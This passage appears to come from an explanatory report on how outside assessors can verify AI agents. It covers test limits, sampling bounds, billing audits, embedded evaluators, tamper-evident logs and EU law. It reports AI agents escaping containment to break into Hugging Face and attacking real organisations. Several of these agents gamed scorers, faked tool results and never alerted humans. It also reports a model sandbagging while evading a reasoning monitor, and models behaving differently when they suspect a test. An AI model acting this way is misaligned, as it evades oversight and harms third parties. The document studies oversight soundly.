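Someone would also have to test the released product's classifiers against an agent that behaves like this, in the configuration customers use, before concluding that they make the product safe. AISI thinks that sandboxing and monitoring may be needed as well, and that both could become less reliable as models improve.

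The test also differed from the product in being a simulation, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that it might be in one. Sometimes it correctly identified errors in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets are fake, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. AISI couldn't determine whether this was the case before the card appeared. It noted that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had acted after wrongly concluding that parts of their environment were simulated.

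A model can also look better than it is if it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. At maximum effort, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo therefore didn't treat the low rates of bad behaviour it found as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

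Apollo also lacked access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of testing with that of the older GPT-5.5. AISI had intended to monitor Astra during its cyber tests using summaries of the model's reasoning, which it received through the same interface as users. On long simulated hacking runs, up to 80% of these summaries were missing.

OpenAI could make its own test much closer to the product. It took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given Codex, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Astra produce a new ending on the production harness with its normal system prompt. A simulator supplied the tool results. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of the new endings as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. To check the simulation, OpenAI showed another model the original and the new run and asked which was real. That model chose the new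 run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell the two apart.

This test differs from the product in far fewer ways than AISI's does. Only OpenAI could have run it, because nobody else has the harness, the prompts and the old conversations together. However, it covers coding tasks by OpenAI's staff, and the hospital's tasks may be quite different.

### When the test environment is not what its documents describe

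So far, the assessor has at least known what she was testing. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations. According to Help Net Security, a misconfiguration had left a third party's test environment connected to the open internet. That month, agents from an internal OpenAI evaluation also escaped containment and reached the AI platform Hugging Face.

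A table of permissions for Anthropic's environment would have wrongly listed internet access as "none", and any conclusion that relied on it would also have been wrong. A high score might reflect outside help as well as the model's ability. A run in which the agent never reached the internet would be poor evidence that the isolation worked, since the agent might not have tried.

The people running a test can easily check part of whether its environment is isolated. Before the agent starts, they can have an ordinary program inside the environment request a page from outside. If the page arrives, the environment isn't isolated. A failed request doesn't prove that every route is closed, but it's better evidence than a diagram of the network. Someone who reads only the published score can't repeat the check.

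A similar-looking incident at AISI in the same month had a different cause. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

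AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the classifiers, so the isolation hadn't failed. OpenAI says AISI meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks, and had enabled the internet so that agents could download tools and work more as a human attacker would. But the agents weren't specifically told not to use the internet in other ways, and the software didn't limit them to the uses AISI intended. AISI stresses that this set-up doesn't reflect how the public uses the models.

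A third kind of error, a set-up mistake, affected AISI's hardest test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which it reported in December. The mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though no login credentials. The models had no internet access during the runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion.

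Because AISI found and published the error, readers can restate the result. It applies to an attacker who already has some access to the network, and doesn't show that the models could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other ways the test range differed from a real company. The models' safeguards were off, there was no security team to respond, one Windows protection was disabled for technical reasons, and the network was small and had no real users. AISI also noted that a better harness, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results. Some differences made the test easier than real life and others made it harder, so their combined effect is unclear.

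TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released version has stricter safeguards against risky cyber requests. This is a fair objection to treating the result as a rate for the released version, but it doesn't show how well the stricter safeguards work.

### How much 300 clean sessions prove

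Suppose the hospital's assessor wants to know whether the agent has a hidden tool that sends data out. She has an ordinary account and no access to the harness, but she can run sessions and look for signs of the tool.

If the tool runs in a fraction *p* of sessions, one session misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If the sessions are independent, *n* of them all miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

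An assessor who examines 300 sessions would miss a tool that runs in 1% of sessions with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The probability rises to 74% for a tool that runs in one session in a thousand.

She can also turn the question round and ask how common the tool could be if all her sessions were clean. By convention, she sets the chance of missing it at 5% and solves for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

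This is close to 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the shortcut the *rule of three*.

| Clean sessions | 95% upper bound on *p* | Possible uses in a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

If an assessor sees no use of a hidden tool in 300 sessions, the tool could still be used in about 10,000 of every million sessions. A popular assistant could reach a million sessions quickly. To rule out a rate above one use in a million, the assessor would need about 3 million sessions with no sign of the tool.

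These results depend on a favourable assumption, that the assessor's sessions are a random sample of everybody's. Hidden tools can easily break this assumption. Suppose a tool runs only for business accounts with a shared mailbox. These accounts make up 2% of sessions, and the tool runs in half of those, or 1% of all sessions. The assessor would probably detect it in a random sample of 300. But if she has a personal account, the tool never runs in her sessions, and she would miss it even after 3 million of them.

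This can happen without anyone intending it. MCP servers may return different tools to users with different credentials, and harnesses can defer loading a tool until a search finds it. A developer who wanted to mislead an assessor could switch the tool off for her account. An agent might also recognise her. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite some initial countermeasures.

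The formula also assumes that she would notice the tool if it ran. Let *d* be the probability that a use leaves a sign she can see. The chance of missing it is then

(1 − *pd*)ⁿ

and 300 clean sessions limit only the product *pd* to 1%. If one use in ten is visible, the tool could be running in about 10% of sessions, or 100,000 in a million. If *d* is zero, the expression equals 1 whatever *p* is, and the clean sessions prove nothing. The calendar company that silently copies every event to an advertiser is a case of this kind, since the copy leaves its server without passing through the user's screen.

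An assessor can sometimes raise *d*. For example, she could put a secret web address, on a site she controls, into a test email. If someone requests that address, she knows that the text was sent somewhere and used. But this test would not detect a recipient who only stores the text.

Test runs can also influence one another. In AISI's incident, one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The 122 runs therefore contained less information than 122 independent runs would have. For the hospital's assessor, a product update is a more common danger. If the developer changes the product after her first 150 sessions, only the remaining 150 apply to the current version, and the bound doubles to 2%.

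The same arithmetic applies to good results on tests in which the assessor can see everything. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which implies a success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. That estimate holds only for that network and starting point, and can't be extended to a network that differs in ways AISI didn't try.

### Hidden work on the bill

The price is usually the one trace of hidden activity that customers can see. Developers often charge by the token, including hidden reasoning tokens, and some tools cost extra for each call. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that customers therefore pay for operations they can't observe, verify or contest. They describe how a provider could inflate the number of tokens or calls, or quietly use a cheaper model or tool than the one the customer paid for. This is a position paper about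 what providers could do, and it doesn't show that any of them has done it.

Suppose a bill lists 12,000 output tokens for an answer of 1,000. The other 11,000 may all be reasoning, or the model may have produced only 10,000 of them and the provider added 1,000. The customer can't check by counting, because he sees only the answer, or by repeating the request, because the model may reason for longer the second time. If the provider did add 1,000 tokens, then at a hypothetical price of $10 per million he would lose one cent, and a company that made a million such requests would lose $10,000.

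An outside assessor could predict how much hidden work a task should need and question bills that are far higher. ARC Prize's costs show how hard this can be. On the Standard harness, the most expensive run, at $49,791, had reasoning switched off, and the cheapest used maximum effort. A customer who expected more reasoning to cost more would have suspected the wrong bill. Prediction might work better for short, routine requests, for which a company has thousands of earlier bills.

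A stronger check requires the provider's cooperation. *CoIn* (Sun et al., 2025) proposes that the provider hash the hidden tokens and combine the hashes into a single one that it can't later change without detection. An auditor then requests a few randomly chosen parts of the hidden text and checks that they match the combined hash and are relevant to the question and the answer.

Random sampling works well here because the auditor draws from the same record used to calculate the bill. If 10% of the blocks were meaningless filler and the auditor could recognise it, a random sample of 30 blocks would contain no filler with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A provider who wanted to cheat would have to pad the record with plausible reasoning instead. The auditor can't use the hashes to detect that padding or to show that a real web search was necessary.

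To detect a cheaper model, an auditor can send the same questions to the service and to a known copy of the promised model, and compare the answers. He can do this if the model's weights are public or if he trusts another source for it. If only one company runs the model, he has no independent copy. The company could use special hardware to prove which model it runs, as with remote connectors, but only if it chose to.

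Bills are of limited use to an assessor looking for a hidden tool. An unexplained charge for a search is good evidence that a search took place, but a tool that the developer doesn't charge for, such as one that collects data for the developer's own purposes, wouldn't appear on the bill.

### Whether query access is enough

An assessor with an ordinary account has *black-box access*, meaning she can send inputs and observe outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this isn't enough. They distinguish black-box access from *white-box access*, which includes the model's weights and internal calculations, and from *outside-the-box access* to information such as documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

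Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. With black-box access, an assessor learns only how the system responds to the inputs she thought of trying.
2. She can't study its components separately, so she often can't tell why it behaved well or how it would behave after a change.
3. With white-box access, she can use the model's internal calculations to search for failures more efficiently, or retrain a copy to bring out abilities that it normally doesn't show.
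4. With outside-the-box access, she can direct her tests at the places where problems are most likely.
5. A rigorous audit therefore needs more than queries.

The second step is especially relevant to agents. Suppose the hospital's agent never leaks data in her test. The model may have ignored the planted instructions, or it may have obeyed them every time while a filter blocked the messages. She can't tell which from outside. The difference matters if the hospital later uses a connector that bypasses the filter, because a model that had been obeying the instructions would then leak data whenever it received them.

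A developer can reply that queries test the whole product, including its harness and safeguards, which is what matters to the hospital. An assessor who studied only the weights would learn nothing about the harness or safeguards. Queries have also revealed serious failures without access to a model's internals. White-box access is riskier for the developer, because anyone who steals the weights has a complete copy of the model. Researchers also still find it hard to predict reliably what a model will do from its internal calculations.

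Much of this reply is right, but it only supports using queries to find failures. A single observed leak disproves the claim that an agent never leaks, however much is hidden from the assessor. Claims that the agent has no hidden tool, or that it won't leak in the hospital's configuration, depend on everything she didn't observe, so clean sessions give her at best the weak bounds calculated above.

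OpenAI's tests of Astra show another way outputs can mislead. When OpenAI told the model to do worse on purpose on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. An assessor who saw only the answers would have recorded 68.9% and had no reason to doubt it. This supports Casper and colleagues, but the rest of the experiment complicates their case. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of them with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Access to the reasoning would therefore have been enough to assess the older model, but not Astra. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows what it can do but doesn't establish whether it would do so by itself.

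To assess hidden tools, an outside assessor most needs the system's configuration, a way to switch its parts on and off, and the traces of her own sessions. The weights matter less because connectors, credentials, approval rules and filters are all outside the model. She could study the weights closely without discovering that the harness offers the model a tool for sending mail. The developer can provide everything she most needs without giving her a copy of the model, so the risk of theft is a weak reason to refuse.

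## Confidential access for outside assessors

A developer that won't publish its tool definitions or traces can still show them to an assessor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The public then learns the assessor's conclusions without seeing the evidence. How far people can rely on those conclusions depends on what the developer let the assessor see and report.

The table shows what the hospital's assessor could find out about an agent's tools at five levels of access.

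| Access | A question it can settle | A question it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the product | Can a planted instruction make the agent leak a record? (One leak is enough for a yes.) | Does the agent have a tool that leaves no visible sign? |
| Tool definitions and permissions | Can the agent write to people outside the hospital? | Has it ever done so against a user's wishes? |
| Traces | Did the model ignore a planted instruction, or did a filter stop the message? | Are there relevant runs that the developer didn't hand over? |
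| Internal staff and systems | Did the developer's selection of traces leave out relevant runs? | Will next month's version have the same tools? |
| Continuous presence | When did a tool's permissions change, and who approved the change? | Did the agent do anything that no system recorded? |

Real arrangements often combine parts of different levels. In the best-documented investigation so far, outsiders received traces and interviewed staff but could not use the main model involved.

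### Six days at OpenAI

Agents that escaped from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. It published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, three outsiders published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

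The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the model's exact reasoning, and a copy of an improvised message board that the agents had used to communicate. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't query the internal model that powered about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for records, which OpenAI supplied in stages.

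| Visit | Records | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries, then about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | Little with confidence, since the full message board arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | The same records, with explanations of how OpenAI had assembled them | The transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
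| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had | The records were nearly complete, and agents had falsified parts of them |

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. During the second visit, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and found that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, but an assessor who had the transcripts and not the message board could not easily have discovered that most of the activity was missing.

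After the third visit, the investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their transcripts, although some matches were only likely. If all 99 are right, the missing agents probably wrote less than 5% of the messages. The investigators had offered to publish earlier with the incomplete set, as long as they could describe its gaps. OpenAI accepted at first, then invited them back to complete the set, which suggests that their right to report the gaps gave the company a reason to fill them.

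The limits on scope were stricter. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, including one that OpenAI had asked for. METR had proposed that independent investigations also look for the cause in a model's training and check whether the developer's remedies would work, which, according to The Decoder, could take weeks or months. Both subjects were out of scope here, as was OpenAI's handling of the incident.

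OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, except for a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' exact reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed thirty such quotations, so the published report paraphrases others and marks them as paraphrases. It begins with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the noted redactions. Readers can't check that statement, but they are better off having it.

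### What only the traces could show

Hugging Face could learn from its own logs that somebody had broken in, but the most surprising findings came from the message board and the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI held. About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it. An outsider who saw only that they had downloaded private data might have concluded that they were mainly looking for answers. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent did so.

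The evidence for these findings varies in strength. The investigators could count agents fairly reliably, but the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents under investigation. These analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and they made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. Sol also classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, and nobody had time to check those classifications carefully. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but couldn't rule it out.

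At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, also contained tool calls whose results an agent had faked. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the command never ran, and the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious tests and might have missed more skilful forgeries.

OpenAI's technical report covers several things the outsiders had agreed not to investigate. According to OpenAI, its agents were already leaving one another messages in May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. These admissions reflect badly on the company, which makes them easier to believe. But customers still have only OpenAI's account of why it didn't act sooner.

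### Evaluators inside the company

An investigation after an incident comes too late to prevent it, and a test just before release can miss problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. The main model involved was never intended for release, so nobody would have given it to outside testers. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model. An assessor can't observe these procedures by testing the model.

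On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same.

Anthropic has gone further in carrying this out. It first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access by 15 October. SecureBio is also working as an evaluator. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes METR's terms. Six people have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly that it considers a redaction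 excessive. OpenAI had much broader powers over the August report.

The six still cannot see some information, including customers' data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and, in general, the architecture of the models. METR could study the traces of Anthropic's own staff, but the traces of a hospital's agent, for example, are probably customer data. So even an evaluator with a desk in the building might not see how customers' agents use their tools.

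OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He points out that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different promise, the voluntary accord AI companies signed at the White House in September. He hopes this first phase will lead to the access Altman promised.

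Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that even Anthropic's arrangement includes enough people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. The experience at OpenAI supports his view, since three people needed six days and a lot of help from software to understand one week of one incident.

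### Logs that reveal tampering

An assessor inside the company still depends on records that she didn't make. If the developer, an intruder or an agent can edit a log without leaving a trace, she can't rely on it. A *tamper-evident log* makes later edits visible with the hash functions described earlier:

1. The logging software computes a hash of the first entry.
2. For every later entry, it hashes the new text together with the previous hash. In symbols, *hₙ* = H(*hₙ₋₁*, *eₙ*), where *eₙ* is the new entry and H is the hash function. Each hash therefore depends on every entry before it.
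3. At regular intervals, the software sends the latest hash to someone outside the company, such as the assessor.
4. When she later receives the log, she recomputes the hashes from the beginning and compares them with those she already holds.

If an assessor receives a hash of the log after every 100 entries and somebody later deletes entry 350, the hash for the first 300 entries will still match, but the hash for the first 400 won't. She then knows the first change is somewhere between entries 301 and 400, though she can't recover the deleted entry from the hashes. The inventory by Dutta and Moharir has a place for a company to state whether its logs resist tampering, so a buyer could at least ask.

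A log of this kind would have shown the investigators at OpenAI where records were missing. They estimate that restarts of the containers, the closed environments in which the agents ran, erased records of 3 to 4% of the relevant activity. The log would not have exposed the faked tool results, which were already false when the software recorded them. To catch those, the company needs a second record that the agent can't reach, such as a log of network traffic recorded by a separate machine.

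### Committing to a private list of tools

A developer can commit to a private list of tools by publishing its hash, just as a tester can with secret questions. Suppose it wants to keep the tools of its hospital product private. On 1 March it writes this text:

```
release:  hospital edition 4.2, 1 March
tools:    read_mail, fetch_page, send_mail, log_usage
random:   k7Qw92xLmD04vTzR8bHs61NcYp3eUfJa
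```

The example then continues as follows, with invented and shortened hashes:

1. The developer hashes the text and publishes the result, 7c1e…b04a, with the date and the name of the release.
2. In June the hospital's assessor signs a confidentiality agreement and receives the text.
3. She hashes it herself. If she gets 7c1e…b04a, she has the list from 1 March.
4. If the developer had removed log_usage before showing her the list, she would get a completely different hash, perhaps e93d…15f8.

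The random characters stop outsiders from guessing the list. Without them, anyone who knew that the developer chose from 20 possible tools would have only 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations to try. An ordinary computer could hash them all in seconds to find the match. Adding 32 random characters to the text creates far too many possibilities to try.

The developer could cheat by publishing separate hashes for the full list and a shorter one, then revealing whichever list suited it. To prevent this, it should publish exactly one hash for each release, in a place where everyone can see all the hashes. The developer could also leave log_usage off the list from the start. The assessor can look for this in the traces, because any tool that appears in a trace must also be on the list.

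### Proving which software a machine runs

An assessor who reviews the calendar company's code still needs to know that its server runs that code. *Hardware attestation* can provide evidence of this, with a processor designed for the purpose:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a private key into the processor and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the server starts the calendar program in a protected part of memory, the processor computes a hash of the program.
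3. The assessor, or a user's harness, sends the server a new random number.
4. The processor signs the program's hash together with that number. The number shows that the answer is fresh and not a copy of an old one.
5. The assessor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the program's hash with the hash of the code she reviewed.

A match is good evidence that one machine is running the reviewed program, but the company could divert data to another machine. To prevent this, the protected program can create a key pair and include the public key in the signed answer. If the user's harness encrypts events with that key, only that program can read them.

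The assessor also has to consider what the program does with the data. If the reviewed code takes the address of a backup server from a settings file that isn't part of the hash, the company could enter an advertiser's address there. She would need to insist that the hash cover the settings too. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because a flaw in the chip could let the company forge the proof.

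### What exported logs contribute

Customers can also supply evidence. According to OpenAI (2026), businesses can export logs from Codex to their own systems. The logs can include users' prompts, approval decisions, tool call results, MCP server use, and network connections that the software allowed or blocked.

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a company's coding agents contacted unfamiliar websites in October without a person's consent. She can take the connections that Codex allowed, exclude those to sites on the company's approved list, and look for an approval before each of the others. She must also check who gave each approval, because Codex has a mode in which another agent approves low-risk requests, and even high-risk ones if the user has given enough authority.

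If a subagent made one of these connections and the main agent's instruction to it is encrypted, she could report the connection but not which agent was at fault. *Codex Is Still Open Source* concludes that how far anyone can audit such a system will increasingly depend on what the provider exposes to the customer's software. With the customer's permission, OpenAI could decrypt the instruction for an assessor, who could then compare it with the user's request.

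The customer's logs also have gaps, because the customer can choose whether to record prompts and may have deleted older logs. If the customer itself is under audit, it should send the logs to a system that the staff being checked can't edit.

### Choosing and paying the assessor

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike banks, choose their examiners and could decline to invite them again.

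The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation. The two companies also run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet.

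METR took no payment from OpenAI for the August investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. But refusing a fee doesn't make an assessor fully independent. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Their admission gives readers a reason to look for such pressure in the wording and emphasis as well as in the facts.

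Assessors also need employees who will tell them where to look. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, assessors will learn less from OpenAI's staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

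Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish traces that show what engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Publishing them would let anyone check the investigators' reading of the agents' motives. But the transcripts also contained working credentials and methods of attack, so somebody would have to edit them first, and readers would have to trust the editor. A second assessor could check a sample of the unedited originals without their being published. If the first team had published a hash of its records, the second could confirm that it had received the same ones.

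### Stating how strong the evidence is

An independent report can lend credibility to claims that nobody independent has checked. The profiles that Hsu and colleagues propose for banks' agents guard against this by labelling evidence as "asserted", "validated" (by the company) or "verified" (by an independent assessor). Each profile includes hashes of the evidence. An agent that fails a safety minimum can't get a profile, however good its average results are. Similar labels would have helped readers of the two August reports.

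| Claim | Basis | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack | The outsiders' analysis of transcripts and messages | Verified, for the agreed dates |
| OpenAI had not redacted the transcripts | OpenAI's word, though the outsiders noticed no redactions | Asserted |
| The outsiders missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July | OpenAI's word and one transcript | Asserted |
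| The safeguards in OpenAI's products would have detected the incident | OpenAI's own analysis, which the outsiders didn't assess | Validated at most |

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar approach for embedded evaluators. The developer makes specific safety claims, the evaluators try to confirm or refute them, and the public gets a report of the results. For example, evaluators could test the claim that "no agent in our company can reach the internet without passing through this monitor". But a developer might claim only what it expects to prove, so evaluators should also be free to investigate things it hasn't mentioned.

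Each report should also state what access the assessor had. For the hospital's agent, a few lines would be enough:

```
Tested:             version 4.2 with the hospital's own connectors
Received:           all tool definitions and 500 complete traces
Selection:          assessor drew traces at random from October's runs
Not received:       system prompt, instructions to subagents
Publication limits: developer may withhold unfixed flaws for 90 days
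Paid by:            the hospital
```

Readers can use this to judge the conclusions for themselves. If a forbidden tool appears in none of the 500 traces, and the traces record every tool call, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the share of October's runs that used it. The traces would not support this bound if the developer had picked them.

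## What the law requires and what it lets developers withhold

OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders read its agents' transcripts, but it set the dates and could remove text from their report. Some laws give people a right to information whether or not the developer agrees. The most detailed is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which takes effect in stages. In the United States, several states have passed laws aimed at the largest developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary early in 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

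The AI Act has no special category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act regulates "AI systems" and "general-purpose AI models", and that an agent is a system. Duties under the Act also depend on a party's role. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the roles in their current form. A *provider* develops a system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, but people who use one privately don't count.

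Most of the duties to document a system apply only if it is *high-risk*, meaning it is part of certain regulated products or serves a listed purpose such as recruitment. They were due to start in August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed them to December 2027. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me*, the date for regulated products is August 2028.

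| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53) | August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50(1)) | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on generated content (Article 50(2)) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Documentation, logs, instructions and supplier agreements for high-risk systems (Articles 11 to 13 and 25(4)) | 2 December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products |

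### The person dealing with the agent

Article 50(1) requires providers of systems that interact with people to design those systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. It makes exceptions where this is obvious and for some law enforcement systems, but not for trade secrets.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, apply this duty to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence, negotiate or buy things. The Commission wants such an agent to disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If a provider can't predict whether an agent will deal with people, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

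In the EU, Dana should therefore learn that software wrote to her about the meeting. A label at the top of the email would be enough, but a notice in the terms and conditions, a hidden watermark or the word "assistant" would not. She wouldn't need a notice if the employee had reviewed the draft and sent it himself, but the duty still applies if he merely could have reviewed it. Claude Code's undercover mode forbids the agent from mentioning that it is an AI, which would be hard to reconcile with this duty if the agent discussed a change with a project's maintainers.

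The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Article 50(1) itself mentions only the fact that someone is dealing with an AI, so a developer could argue that it doesn't have to name the person behind the agent.

The duty is also owed only to people. A shopping agent that requests pages from a website's server isn't interacting with a person, so Article 50(1) wouldn't itself require Perplexity's Comet to identify itself to Amazon.

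This duty does not require the agent to describe its tools. Dana learns that a program wrote to her, but not that it can read her earlier messages or which company runs its mail connector. The guidelines come closest to addressing permissions in a footnote, which suggests that electronic certificates in the EU's planned digital wallets could verify an agent's identity and authorisations. ChatGPT Agent's signature verifies its identity but not its authorisations.

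Other EU laws fill some of the gaps. The European Commission notes in its guidelines that traders must tell consumers the main characteristics of a service before they sign up, and must not mislead them by omission. An agent's ability to send mail without asking could reasonably count as a main characteristic, though the guidelines don't say so. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to tell people who receives their personal data, but a general notice can name categories such as "service providers". People can also request a copy of their data, so Dana might obtain the instruction telling a subagent not to mention the budget review to her, if the employer has a readable copy. Companies may cite trade secrets in response to such requests, but according to the GDPR's preamble, they shouldn't refuse all information for that reason.

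California's 2018 bot disclosure law is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote. An agent that reschedules a meeting without disclosing that it's a bot wouldn't break this law.

### The business deploying it

Article 13 of the EU AI Act will entitle the deployer of a high-risk system to instructions covering the system's capabilities, its limits, the human oversight it needs and how to collect and interpret its logs. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. Article 11 requires technical documentation, which the provider must keep ready for regulators. The documentation must explain, among other things, how the system interacts with outside software. This is probably the nearest the Act comes to requiring a list of an agent's tools, but the deployer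 has no general right to see the documentation.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, not its tools. In the overview by Nannini and colleagues, an agent that ranks job applicants and arranges interviews through a calendar is high-risk, while one that uses the same mail and calendar tools to arrange sales meetings normally isn't. A business that buys the sales agent has to obtain information about it through its contract.

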